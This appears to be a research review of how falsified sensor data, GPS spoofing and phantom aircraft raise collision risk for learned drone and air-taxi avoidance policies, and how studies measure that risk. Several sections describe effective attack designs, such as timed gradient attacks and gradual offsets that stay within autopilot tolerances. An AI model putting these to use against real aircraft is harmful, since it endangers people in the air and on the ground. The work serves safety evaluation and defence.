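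In a 2024 MIT thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Advanced Air Mobility Systems*, Pieper falsified the observations that one target aircraft received in AAM-Gym, without using its internal workings. Pieper reports a higher risk of near mid-air collisions at several traffic densities. This attacker is more limited than the one Zongo and colleagues assume, since the other aircraft keep their accurate data.

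An attacker could also disrupt these policies without sending false data. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) proposes adding one misbehaving agent, whose actions influence the others through what they correctly observe. In air traffic, this would be a drone that reports its true position but flies in a way that disrupts other aircraft. Checking the accuracy of its reports would not reveal the attack.

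### Why a small change can be physically impossible

Most gradient attacks measure the size of a change by the maximum norm, which is the largest shift in any single number. The norm considers one observation at a time, whereas a real aircraft produces a sequence of positions that have to fit together. Over a time step Δt, the change in reported position should roughly match the reported velocity ṽ:

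p̃ₜ₊₁ − p̃ₜ ≈ ṽₜΔt

The table shows three kinds of false data for a drone whose true speed is 20 m/s. Positive errors put the drone's reported position ahead of its true position.

| False data | Position error in five successive seconds | Distance apparently flown between them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m shift in the second and fifth readings only | 0, 60, 0, 0, 60 m | 80, −40, 20, 80 m |
| Constant offset of 60 m | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 m | 20, 20, 20, 20 m |
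| Offset growing by 1 m/s | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 m | 21, 21, 21, 21 m |

All three stay within Zongo and colleagues' position bound, but the first is impossible because the drone seems to fly at 80 m/s, more than twice its top speed of 36 m/s, and then backwards at 40 m/s. Its reported speed meanwhile stays between 18 and 22 m/s because the speed bound allows an error of only 2 m/s.

Zongo and colleagues calculate the false observation separately for each ownship, so two drones that receive the same broadcast from a third could get different positions for it in the same second. One position might be shifted 60 m east and the other 60 m west. If the third drone's receiver were falsified instead, it would broadcast the same wrong position to every aircraft.

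A believable attack can also lie far outside the norm bound. The growing offset in the last row passes 60 m after a minute and reaches 300 m after five, though the apparent speed never differs from the true speed by more than 1 m/s. A test limited to 60 m would exclude most of that attack. Deleting an aircraft can change an entry by hundreds of metres, even though a missing aircraft is ordinary.

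A more dangerous deletion can have a smaller norm. In AAM-Gym, hiding an intruder sets its distance entry to zero, so hiding one 200 m away changes the entry by only 200 m, while hiding one 2 km away is less dangerous but changes it by 2,000 m.

A better bound would apply to the whole sequence, as Panda and colleagues' limits on rate and acceleration do. Even those limits don't guarantee that the values are consistent with each other. The false velocity has to include the rate at which the position offset grows, and any distance calculated from the false position has to change with that position.

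### The simulators

Several of these studies use BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. Zongo and colleagues use it with a point-mass model, which treats each aircraft as a single moving point. Every second, the simulator updates each aircraft's position by adding the distance flown and any drift from wind. The model leaves out the motors and the tilt of the airframe, and a drone reaches its commanded speed within one second.

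Drones enter each route at random times, at least 30 seconds apart, or 600 m at cruise speed. They follow the route exactly, even when their position data are false. A real drone that navigated by a position 60 m too far east would fly 60 m west of its route. In this simulation, false data can affect only the choice of speed, so the experiments omit conflicts caused by drones straying sideways.

In the simulation, all messages arrive instantly and at the same time. In practice, if a position report is one second old, an intruder flying at 20 m/s is 20 m ahead of its reported position. Even without an attacker, this delay causes an error equal to a third of the simulated attack's position bound.

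AAM-Gym is a layer on top of a simulator such as BlueSky. It gives every algorithm the same inputs, actions and safety measures, so researchers can compare them on identical traffic. Brittain and colleagues' example uses New York helicopter routes with 29 landing sites. They trained policies on a scenario with 100 aircraft and tested them on a longer one with 678. The simulation models air taxis as conventional helicopters and starts them at cruising height. The policy can't make them climb, descend or turn.

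The purpose-built simulators allow more freedom of movement but less interaction, as the table shows.

| Study | Simulator | What the policy controls | What other aircraft do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zongo and colleagues | BlueSky | Speed on a fixed route | Follow the same policy |
| Brittain and colleagues | AAM-Gym with BlueSky | Speed on a fixed route | Follow the same policy |
| Wang and colleagues | Purpose-built, two-dimensional | Speed and heading | Hold speed and heading |
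| Panda and colleagues | Purpose-built, three-dimensional | Path around obstacles | Fly preset paths |

In the last two simulators, only one aircraft reacts. They can show false data leading the ownship into an intruder, but not an error spreading from aircraft to aircraft. They would also tend to overstate the danger of a single mistake, because the intruder cannot move out of the way.

The scale of Panda and colleagues' simulator is also a problem. The start and goal are about 13 units apart, and the drone has a protective radius of 1.5 units. One spoofing test uses a constant offset of 0.05 units, while the growing offset may reach 8 m. If a unit is a metre, as Panda and Guo's closely related set-up suggests, the first offset is negligible and the second is more than half the length of the flight. Neither offset resembles a 60 m error on a 10 km delivery route.

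### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for ways to make a system fail, whereas the attack functions above all generate false data from a formula. A second learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of other aircraft, and is rewarded when the system under test fails. It uses only what happened in each run, so it works without access to the tested policy's internal workings.

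In its standard form, the search looks for the likeliest failure. It chooses a sequence of disturbances a₁, a₂, … that ends in a collision and has the largest possible value of

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂) + …

where P is the probability of each disturbance given what came before. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Three mild disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001, so the search prefers them to one freak event with a probability of 0.0001. This gives engineers a failure worth fixing instead of an absurd one.

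Guo and colleagues trace the method to a 2015 study of airborne collision avoidance systems. Their 2023 version extended it to traffic in which many aircraft follow a learned policy. In the BlueSky simulator, 30 airliners flew along two crossing routes and updated their speeds every 12 seconds. The test program controlled between one and five of them. It received the full reward when an aircraft it controlled came within 3 nautical miles of another, and a smaller reward when one came within 10. The program falsified no data, and the learned policy had complete information about the traffic.

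When the test program controlled two aircraft, an average of 3.9 aircraft per run came into conflict, compared with 2.1 when those two changed speed at random. Conflicts between aircraft that both followed the learned policy also became more common, which suggests that the hostile aircraft pushed others into each other's way. With five hostile aircraft, though, the average was 5.3 under the trained program, barely more than the 5.2 under random behaviour.

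A second part of the test program varied the minimum and maximum speeds allowed in the airspace to search for unsafe settings instead of unsafe manoeuvres. A third part combined the hostile aircraft with changes to the minimum speed. A policy that handles either problem alone may not handle both at once.

This version dropped the likelihood term, so its reward depends only on distance and it finds manoeuvres that cause conflicts regardless of how probable they are. Pieper's later thesis studied false observations instead of hostile aircraft, again without access to the policy's internals. To search for the most likely failure under spoofing, a test program would need to control the position offsets and have a probability for each sequence of them. Those probabilities would have to come from records of real interference, including how large the errors were, how long they lasted and how many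 aircraft they affected at once.

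## How is the effect on safety measured?

A simulator holds the true position of every aircraft, so researchers can measure how close two drones came even when both acted on false data. Researchers can turn those distances into a score in several ways, and some published scores don't use distance at all.

### Counting close approaches

The broadest measure is the number of losses of separation. It gives researchers plenty of events to analyse, but it counts a brief dip just inside the limit the same as a near collision. The total also depends on whether researchers count pairs of aircraft or seconds. Under Zongo and colleagues' 500 m limit, one drone following another at 450 m for three minutes counts as one event by pairs and 180 by seconds.

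NMACs are rarer and more serious. Zongo and colleagues report the average number per episode (one simulated run of traffic). That average depends on how many aircraft fly and for how long. Doubling the number of aircraft roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet, so a busier simulation produces more NMACs under the same policy. The average also doesn't show whether NMACs are clustered, since ten NMACs in 100 episodes could have occurred in ten different episodes or all in one.

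*Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, counts NMACs per flight hour. This corrects for the length of the run, but it makes policies that delay aircraft look safer. Suppose two policies each result in ten NMACs among the same flights, but under the second the aircraft fly so slowly that the flights take 200 hours in total instead of 100. The second policy then has half the NMAC rate. Falsified data can cause this kind of delay, because false alarms make drones slow down. Counting NMACs per completed flight avoids the problem.

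Minimum separation is the shortest distance between any two aircraft during an episode. It can show that margins are shrinking before the first NMAC. Zongo and colleagues average it over 100 episodes, which can hide a dangerous one. If nine episodes have a minimum of 200 m and a tenth has 20 m, the average is 182 m. Minimum separation also doesn't account for closing speed. Two drones 120 m apart on parallel routes have far more time to react than two flying directly toward each other.

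The share of conflict-free flights is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how severe the conflicts were or how often they recurred. If 98% of 1,000 flights are free of conflict, the other 20 could be ten unrelated pairs or a single jam at a merging point. The percentage is the same in both cases, although a jam would suggest that one false position had affected many aircraft.

### Why raw NMAC counts don't compare

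For crewed aircraft, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is standardly defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Studies of learned policies use various other limits.

| Study | Aircraft | Threshold for an NMAC, or the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
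| Katz and colleagues (standard definition) | Crewed aircraft | 152 m horizontally and 30 m vertically |
| Zongo and colleagues | Delivery drones | 100 m |
| Brittain and colleagues | Air taxis | 150 m |
| *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM* | Air taxis at one height | 150 m, with 10 m for a collision |
| Guo and colleagues | Airliners | 3 nautical miles, about 5,600 m |
| Panda and colleagues | One drone among moving obstacles | 1.5 abstract units |

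If aircraft cross at the same height on straight lines, and all miss distances are equally likely, the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) is proportional to the horizontal distance threshold. Raising the threshold from 100 m to 150 m then increases the count by 50%, even though the aircraft fly exactly as before. When heights differ, counting only aircraft within 30 m of each other vertically excludes many of these NMACs.

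In *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues trace the standard limits to a 1983 safety study of TCAS, which based them mainly on the size of the aircraft that would carry the system. Earlier work had used limits from 250 to 1,500 feet. They also cite eight publications that use the term NMAC without defining it. They argue that the standard volume is too large for encounters between small drones and overstates the risk of collision.

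The likelihood that an NMAC would be a collision depends on the types of aircraft involved. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) uses estimates that 2.5% of NMACs between two crewed aircraft would be collisions, compared with 0.06% to 0.1% of those between a drone and a crewed aircraft. Zongo and colleagues' summary refers to "near-zero collision rates", but they counted approaches within 100 m.

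### Reward, mission success and perceived clearance

Total reward is always available, but it is a poor substitute for separation because it adds up different things. Under Zongo and colleagues' reward, a drone that follows another at 300 m for four minutes loses 0.04 points a second, or 9.6 points in total. In the earlier crossing example, where two drones pass 57 m apart if neither reacts, each loses about 7.5 points, so it scores better than the following drone despite having had an NMAC.

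The reward used by Panda and colleagues combines progress towards the goal with penalties for being near obstacles, so a shorter flight can offset a closer pass. The collision penalty, as printed, is minus the distance to the obstacle divided by the protected radius, which gives −1 at the edge of the protected zone and 0 at the obstacle's centre. If the code matches the formula, the penalty oddly shrinks as the drone gets closer.

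Mission success can overstate or understate safety. Panda and colleagues count a mission as successful if the drone reaches its destination within 500 decision steps, however close it came to anything on the way. A drone can therefore succeed after passing an obstacle inside the safety margin, or fail without ever having a conflict because long detours used up its steps. Panda and colleagues warn against treating mission success as a measure of collisions, and this caution applies to the mission-success results of their curriculum training.

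Another measure is the gap between perceived and true clearance, which is the smallest distance to an obstacle that the drone perceived minus the smallest true distance. The gap measures how far the attack distorted the drone's perception of its surroundings, but not how much danger the drone was in. A drone that perceives 210 m when the true clearance is 150 m has a gap of 60 m, while one that perceives 25 m when the true clearance is 20 m has a gap of only 5 m but is much closer to a collision. The two minimum distances may also come from different moments in the flight.

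Panda and colleagues interpret a small gap as a sign that the policy keeps a more accurate internal picture of the risk. That seems too generous, because the policy cannot undo the offset in its position data. In this attack the offset grows only when the drone is near an obstacle, so a policy could get a small gap just by staying farther away.

### The risk ratio and its two parts

Tests of certified systems mostly compare each encounter with what would have happened without the system:

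risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system)

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means the aircraft would be safer without it. According to estimates from earlier simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of roughly 0.13) if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 (roughly 0.016) if both do and their pilots respond.

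The ratio has two parts, which Underhill and colleagues calculate separately. *Unresolved* NMACs would have happened without the system, which failed to prevent them. *Induced* NMACs happen only because the system made an aircraft manoeuvre. Chludzinski (1999) describes the same distinction in tests of TCAS software that replayed each encounter without TCAS for comparison. With one version of the software, 639 simulated encounters ended in an NMAC even though both pilots had followed their instructions properly.

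Falsified data can raise both parts. Hiding a real conflict leaves an NMAC unresolved, while inventing a conflict or reversing a conflict's geometry can induce an NMAC. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Invented results for 10,000 encounters | Accurate data | Falsified data |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without the system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unresolved NMACs | 50 | 200 |
| Induced NMACs | 10 | 90 |
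| Risk ratio | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29 |

Under attack, the system is still much better than no avoidance system, but NMACs are nearly five times as frequent as with accurate data. Researchers need both comparisons, but Zongo and colleagues compare two learned policies with each other and don't report a run with no avoidance, so readers cannot tell from their results at what point a misled policy becomes worse than none.

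The risk ratio also depends on the mix of encounters. In the invented example, the falsified data caused an NMAC in 1% of the 9,000 encounters that would have been harmless. If only 100 of the 10,000 encounters would have ended in an NMAC without the system, and the policy failed at the same rates, there would be 20 unresolved and 99 induced NMACs. The risk ratio would then be 1.19, meaning that the same policy under the same attack would be worse than no policy.

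Some test sets cannot reveal induced NMACs. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) evaluates collision avoidance on 1,000 encounters that all end in an NMAC if nobody acts. This is a sensible way to test whether a system detects real threats, but the set contains no harmless encounters that a false alarm could turn into an NMAC, so it would miss much of the harm from phantom aircraft.

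Brittain and colleagues calculated the risk ratio for learned policies that received accurate data. Their best policy scored 0.01 on the traffic scenario it had trained on and 0.49 on a larger, unfamiliar one. Any test of falsified data has to separate the effect of the attack from this effect of unfamiliar traffic. They also calculated the ratio for losses of well clear. On the larger scenario, one of the other two policies had a slightly lower ratio than the other for NMACs (0.57 against 0.59) but a higher one for losses of well clear (0.87 against 0.78). An attack could also look worse on one measure and milder on the other.

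Unresolved near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are hard to distinguish from induced ones in continuous traffic. One early speed change alters which aircraft meet for the rest of the run, so later encounters have no counterpart in the run without avoidance. The ratio of total NMACs with avoidance to total NMACs without it is still usable because it doesn't require matching individual encounters.

The risk ratio does not count unnecessary manoeuvres, so engineers usually report an alert rate beside it. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), Katz and colleagues found that changing speed alone gave risk ratios 6 to 69 times as high as turning, climbing or descending, and three to four times as many alerts. This is relevant to Zongo and colleagues' speed-only policy, although Katz and colleagues note that speed changes may be more useful for keeping aircraft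 apart earlier, before a collision is imminent.

### What 100 clean episodes can show

Suppose a policy has no NMAC in 100 independent episodes. If each episode has probability p of containing one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The test therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, a true rate above about 3% per episode, but it can't rule out lower rates. For n episodes without an NMAC, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such episodes.

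Collision rates in aviation are much lower. Katz and colleagues put the risk of mid-air collision at about one per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners and one per 4 million for US general aviation, which covers most private flying. These achieved rates serve as the benchmark for rates per flight hour, because the only formal requirement that Underhill and colleagues test against is a ratio. The ASTM standard for drones sets an NMAC risk ratio of 0.30 for encounters with crewed aircraft that lack ADS-B.

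To compare these with a simulation, suppose each episode contains 60 drone flights (an invented number) of 500 seconds, the time needed to fly 10 km at 20 m/s. Then 100 episodes contain about 830 flight hours, and seeing no NMACs in them rules out only rates above one per 280 hours. If one NMAC in ten were a collision, matching general aviation would require fewer than one NMAC per 400,000 hours. Demonstrating that directly would take 1.2 million flight hours without an NMAC, or about 144,000 episodes. Matching jet airliners would take more than 23 million episodes.

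Some studies reach such low numbers by multiplying by the benefit of other safety layers. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM* does not simulate a last-resort avoidance system but multiplies its estimated collisions by 0.005, an assumed risk ratio for ACAS X. This is reasonable if the last layer fails independently of the others. Under spoofing, the layers may fail together because the same false position could reach both.

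The calculation for clean episodes also requires the episodes to be independent. Brittain and colleagues ran each policy 100 times on each scenario, and one policy's risk ratio had a standard deviation of zero. Its 100 runs evidently gave the same result, so they provide about as much information as one run. Even independent episodes test only one trained network. Retraining from a different random start can produce a network with different weaknesses, and Panda and colleagues list tests across independently trained networks as future work.

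### Encounter models and importance sampling

Engineers who test certified systems face the same shortage of rare events, so they simulate short encounters instead of whole days of traffic. An *encounter model* is a probability model of how aircraft behave when they come close to one another. Katz and colleagues describe recent US models that engineers built from nine months of radar tracks. The engineers extracted close encounters from the tracks and fitted two linked probability networks to them. One network generates the starting positions, speeds and heights, and preserves the real dependencies between them, such as higher aircraft tending to fly faster. The other generates the changes from each moment to the next.

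Separate models cover aircraft under air traffic control and aircraft flying visually. In the first, the two aircraft's movements are related because a controller is directing both, while the second draws each aircraft's movements independently. The tests can be very large. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports generating 500,000 encounters to assess version 7.1 of TCAS.

Most randomly drawn encounters are harmless, and Katz and colleagues point out that an NMAC probability of one in a billion would take billions of them to estimate. *Importance sampling* reduces the work by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then giving each a smaller weight:

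weight = real probability of the encounter / probability of drawing it in the test

In an invented example, close passes make up 1% of real encounters but half of the 10,000 encounters in a test. Each close pass gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other encounter gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 100 close passes end in an NMAC and no other encounters do, the estimated probability of an NMAC is 100 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.02%. Underhill and colleagues used this method to include more encounters with small horizontal and vertical miss distances, and calculated risk ratios from the weighted counts.

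Falsified data can reduce this efficiency. If a phantom aircraft causes one NMAC among the ordinary encounters in the example, that event has a weight of 1.98, as much as 99 of the others combined, and the estimate almost doubles. The estimate is still correct on average, but it now depends heavily on whether the test happened to include that one event. A sampler designed for failures that occur without falsified data concentrates on small miss distances, whereas an attack can create danger in encounters that would normally be safe. One remedy is the cross-entropy method, which Katz and colleagues describe as adjusting the sampling over several rounds. An attack study would have to run it with the false data included.

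Encounter models also mostly cover two aircraft at a time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found from radar records that encounters with several aircraft were rarer than pairs but more frequent than expected, and extended its models to generate them. Tests limited to pairs would miss the domino effect described earlier. Delivery drones are harder to model because there is little real traffic to draw on. Katz and colleagues say that designers must then rely on expert judgement, so the weights are partly a matter of opinion.

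## How much do falsified inputs raise collision risk in simulation?

Simulated aircraft that follow ordinary learned policies collide more often when their data are false. No single figure describes the increase, because the experiments differ in which aircraft receive false data, whether other aircraft react and what counts as a failure.

### Attacking safety and progress separately

Wang and colleagues describe their 2022 study as the first on the vulnerability of learned air traffic controllers to falsified observations. In the simulation, one aircraft follows a learned policy across a flat airspace to a random destination, while each of the others flies its own fixed route. The policy receives 20 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the three nearest aircraft, the controlled aircraft's own position and motion, and its destination. A flight ends when that aircraft arrives or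 collides, or after 1,000 steps.

The reward is one point for arriving, minus one for a collision and minus half a point for a conflict, meaning a loss of separation. Each step subtracts 0.0001 points, so one conflict lowers the reward as much as 5,000 steps of delay. The policy rules out any action with a below-average safety estimate, then picks the remaining action with the highest sum of estimates from its safety and progress networks.

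Wang and colleagues compared this design with three simpler ones on accurate data, using 500 random flights with five routes and 500 with ten. They counted near mid-air collisions as collisions.

| Policy | Collision rate, five routes | Collision rate, ten routes | Average steps to arrive, ten routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all traffic | 5.2% | 15.0% | 203 |
| Two networks, all traffic | 3.0% | 11.8% | 325 |
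| One network, three nearest aircraft | 7.0% | 11.8% | 217 |
| Two networks, three nearest aircraft | 0.6% | 2.0% | 316 |

The 2.0% collision rate is ten flights out of 500, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. The same policy had a conflict rate of 1.02% with ten routes. That figure can't be a share of flights, because aircraft lose separation before they collide, so the share of flights with a conflict must be at least as high as the share with a collision. It is probably a share of time steps, so the two rates aren't comparable.

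The attacks, all with ten routes, aimed at one network at a time. Attacks on the safety network raised the collision and conflict rates and hardly changed the length of flights. Attacks on the progress network made flights longer, as intended, but they also raised collisions and conflicts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra time in traffic, which is plausible. If a 2.0% risk builds up evenly over 316 steps, a flight that lasts the full 1,000 steps has a risk of

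1 − 0.98^(1000/316) ≈ 6%

An attacker who caused nothing but delay could therefore triple the risk of collision.

The timed attack described earlier caused as many collisions as a constant attack while falsifying data at a quarter of the steps, or about 79 in an average flight. It needed only 10% of the steps to match the constant attack's effect on the conflict rate, the length of flights and the share of flights that ran out of steps. When the attacker chose steps at random, it had to falsify data at about half of them before flights became noticeably longer.

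Wang and colleagues plot the collision and conflict rates under attack but don't state them as numbers, so the rates can't be compared exactly with the 2.0%. They set the size of most attacks at 0.03 without converting it to metres, which makes it hard to judge whether a navigation error could be that large. Their results show that well-timed attacks are more effective than badly timed ones. But they didn't test random noise of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from choosing the false values carefully.

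### Why the best policy was the easiest to attack

The timed attack substantially changed the results of only one of the four policies, the one with the 2.0% collision rate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of that policy's safety estimates. In one of their examples, no other aircraft is close, and the safety network rates all actions about equally. In another, traffic is close, and the safety network rates turning right much higher than the other actions, while the progress network gives its highest rating to turning left and accelerating. The attack switches on when the safety network rates some actions much higher than others, so it is better timed when those ratings are accurate.

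Chance may also have made the difference look larger than it was. In 500 flights, random variation typically moves a 12% collision rate by about 1.4 percentage points and a 2% rate by about 0.6. If the attack tests included a similar number of flights, the same increase would have been harder to detect in the weaker policies. The finding is about how much each policy got worse, so the best policy did not necessarily become the most dangerous of the four.

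Wang and colleagues recommend that operators be able to explain a policy's decisions but keep its internal design hidden. That would make this attack harder, though an attacker might still use a stand-in network. A safety network offers little protection if its own inputs are false, because it estimates the safety of a situation that doesn't exist. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *ARMOR* that existing safe reinforcement learning methods are ineffective against attacks on a drone's sensors, though they studied flight control rather than separation.

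### False data combined with lost messages

In their 2023 study of gradient attacks and lost data packets, Panda and Guo compared a safety-oriented network with a plain one and measured conflicts, collisions and fuel use. Measuring fuel helps because it captures needless manoeuvres that never lead to a close approach.

Lost messages can make false data last longer. Suppose a policy keeps using the last report it received until a new one arrives, and that 35% of reports are false at random. If every report arrives, the chance of five false observations in a row is about 0.5%, as calculated earlier. If half the reports are lost, each observation after the first has a 50% chance of simply repeating the one before, and the chance becomes

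0.35 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35)⁴ ≈ 7%

The share of false observations is still 35%, but they now come in longer runs, which give the policy more time to carry out a wrong manoeuvre. Tests with perfect communication would not show this effect.

### One misled aircraft among cooperating ones

In the 2024 thesis, Pieper misled one target aircraft without using knowledge of its internal workings. Collisions were easier to avoid than in Wang and colleagues' test because the other aircraft could react and still had accurate data, including the target's real position.

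The risk of near mid-air collisions still rose, so the neighbouring aircraft did not fully make up for the target's mistakes. This is possibly because policies can change only speed in the separation task that Brittain and colleagues describe for the same test bed, so an aircraft with traffic close ahead and behind can do little to help. Their reward also penalises slow flight and speed changes, which favours holding speed when false data show a clear path.

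The measured effect of misleading one aircraft depends on whether researchers measure risk for that aircraft or for the whole fleet. Among n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the misled aircraft belongs to n − 1 of them, a share of 2/n. Suppose all pairs are equally likely to have a near mid-air collision (NMAC) on accurate data, and false data triple the risk for every pair that includes the misled aircraft. That aircraft's expected number of NMACs would triple, but the fleet's total would rise by only 4/n, which is 20% for 20 aircraft.

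| Aircraft | Pairs that include the target | Share of all pairs | Increase in total NMACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 45 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 49 of 1,225 | 4% | 8% |
| 100 | 99 of 4,950 | 2% | 4% |

In this invented example, the attack looks milder in dense traffic even though the target has more aircraft to hit. An increase much larger than the last column shows would suggest that the target's mistakes were also causing conflicts between other aircraft. Checking this would require separate counts for aircraft pairs that include the target and pairs that don't.

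Pieper also tested a defence called minimax training, which looks for the policy that does best against its worst permitted attack:

maximise over policies [ minimum over attacks of the expected total reward ]

Agents trained this way were more robust to false observations and kept to safety limits better. However, the experiment had only one target. When many aircraft broadcast false positions at once, as in the work of Zongo and colleagues, neighbouring aircraft may no longer have the accurate data they need to compensate.

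### A false position with a working camera

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* tested whether a drone with a false GPS position can still avoid obstacles using its camera, which detects them independently of GPS. The drone's policy receives the distance and direction to the destination and a depth image, in which each pixel records the distance to an object. The false position changed only the distance and direction to the destination, so the depth image stayed accurate, but the drone still flew into an obstacle that was in the image.

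The experimenters attribute this to the network's design. It combines the image with the navigation data before choosing an action, so the same image can lead to different actions. If the destination is in front of an obstacle, the drone should fly straight ahead, but if it is behind the obstacle, the drone has to go around. A false position can make the drone fly straight ahead when it should go around. The network has no rule that gives the camera priority when an obstacle is close.

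The collision described earlier came from a test with no limit on the false position. The attacker needed to know the network's parameters, the drone's position and the view from its camera. In a second test, the false position could change only gradually, within errors that a widely used drone autopilot accepts, and the attacker needed to know only the drone's true position. An obstacle stood 100 m ahead, and the destination was 150 m ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 m to one side.

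The drone collided in both layouts. When the destination was to the side, the false data caused a collision that a straight flight would have avoided, passing about 20 m from the obstacle's centre.

Limiting the false position therefore did not prevent these collisions, but it may have made them less common. The experimenters show individual runs and report no success rates. Even if the two runs were typical, two collisions in two attempts are consistent with a success rate as low as 22%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. The experimenters also simulated the autopilot and the learned policy separately, then applied the autopilot's limit to the policy's inputs. In a complete drone, the autopilot's response to the policy's commands could make a collision more or less likely.

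The obstacle was also stationary, and a drone that can be led into a wall might still avoid a moving intruder. The result is more informative about sensors, since it shows that adding a camera doesn't guarantee protection against a false position if the network can give that position more weight than the image.

Attackers could also falsify the image. The same study cites earlier research on altered depth images but describes that approach as less practical because it requires subtle, precise changes to many pixels.

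### Missions that fail without a collision

Panda and colleagues tested an ordinary learned policy and several hardened ones in simulated traffic, with 100 test flights in each condition. Under a constant position offset, the ordinary policy often used up its 500 steps before reaching the destination. It still did better than the existing hardened policies, the best of which completed 20% to 24% of missions. A policy that Panda and colleagues trained with their own method completed 99% to 100%.

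The ordinary policy and the others that failed apparently did so because of how their networks responded to slightly unfamiliar numbers. Geometry alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. If the reported position is wrong by a constant **b**, a drone that steers accurately on its data ends up a distance |**b**| from the real destination. A large offset would make every such drone miss, because no policy could undo it. One policy almost always arrived, so the offset was probably small enough that a drone could still reach the destination.

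Under the gradual offset, which made the nearest obstacle seem farther away, most policies still reached the destination but took longer. The two attacks also differed in the direction of the offset and in when they acted, so this result doesn't show that gradual attacks are milder in general.

Neither result gives a collision rate, since mission success does not measure separation. Both also compare policies under the same attack, so they show which policy performed best but not how much the attack increased the danger. For the ordinary policy, the safest conclusion is that a constant error can stop a mission even without a collision. On a real drone with a limited battery, delay could also become a safety problem.

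### Phantom aircraft

No published study appears to have tested a learned avoidance policy against phantom aircraft. The nearest evidence comes from ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Engineers compute the logic of ACAS X by optimisation instead of writing it by hand. In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues worked out an attacker's constraints from technical standards and ran simulated attacks against the standardised ACAS X code.

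The attacker triggered a false alert in 44% of cases, and in 79% of cases at lower altitudes. The alerts led to an average altitude change of 590 feet (about 180 m). That is nearly six times the 100-foot vertical limit in the standard definition of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so a false alert could move an aircraft to another's altitude.

Smith and colleagues measured alerts and altitude changes, and most of these manoeuvres would harm nobody in empty sky. The chance that one causes a near mid-air collision (NMAC) depends on the traffic nearby. We also can't use their figures to predict how often a learned policy would react to a phantom aircraft. A delivery drone that controls only its speed would brake or accelerate instead of climbing, so the aircraft most at risk would be the drone just ahead or behind it on the same route.

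### How knowledge, size and density change the result

The table compares the attacks on learned policies for which the direction of the effect is clear.

| Test | What the attacker knows | Do other aircraft react? | Effect of the false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, timed attack | The complete network | No | More collisions and conflicts |
| Pieper | Not the target's internal workings | Yes | Higher NMAC risk at several densities |
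| *GPS Spoofing Attacks*, no limit | The network, drone position and camera view | No, fixed obstacle | Collision in an illustrated run |
| *GPS Spoofing Attacks*, gradual change | The drone's true position | No, fixed obstacle | Collisions in both layouts |
| Panda and colleagues, constant offset | Nothing about the policy | No, preset paths | Many missions not completed |
| Panda and colleagues, gradual offset | True positions of drone and obstacle | No, preset paths | Longer flights, mostly completed |

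Attackers could cause harm without knowing the network. Knowing it may let them falsify fewer observations, since Wang and colleagues' attacker could leave three-quarters of the observations unchanged. But none of these experiments compares an attacker who knows the network with one who doesn't, using the same policy and size of error, so the advantage of knowing the network remains unmeasured.

A second recurring result is that accurate information from another sensor or aircraft gave only partial protection. In Pieper's study, risk rose even though the neighbouring aircraft had correct data, and the camera-equipped drone still had collisions even though its image of the obstacle was correct. Designs that rely on a second sensor or aircraft to catch a mistake therefore also need the policy to give the sensor's data enough weight, or the other aircraft to have time and room to act.

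The size of the changes had a less consistent effect. Larger changes to the observation did more harm in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the gradual attack on the camera-equipped drone shows that small changes can also do harm if they build up in one direction.

Density is the hardest influence to isolate because busier traffic is more dangerous even with accurate data. The collision rate of Wang and colleagues' best policy more than tripled, from 0.6% to 2.0%, when the number of routes doubled. They ran their attacks only with ten routes, so their results can't show whether density makes an attack worse. Researchers would need to calculate

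NMAC rate with false data / NMAC rate with accurate data

separately at each density. If that ratio stayed at 2 while traffic doubled, the attack would cause more NMACs in total without becoming any more effective.

Panda and colleagues suggest one way dense traffic could make false data more harmful. In their densest traffic, the drone had fewer safe manoeuvres to choose from, and position errors made its detours longer. However, unfamiliar traffic could produce a similar pattern. Panda and Guo's 2025 work on policy switching trained both ordinary and hardened policies with one moving obstacle and tested them with four, a change that a policy might handle badly even with accurate data.

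False data can also disrupt systems that involve no learning. *Action robust reinforcement learning for air mobility deconfliction against conflict induced spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2024) first measured how spoofing designed to cause conflicts affected existing geometric navigation methods, then trained a policy to counter it. Some of the extra risk in the experiments above may therefore arise in any system that acts on false data, learned or not.

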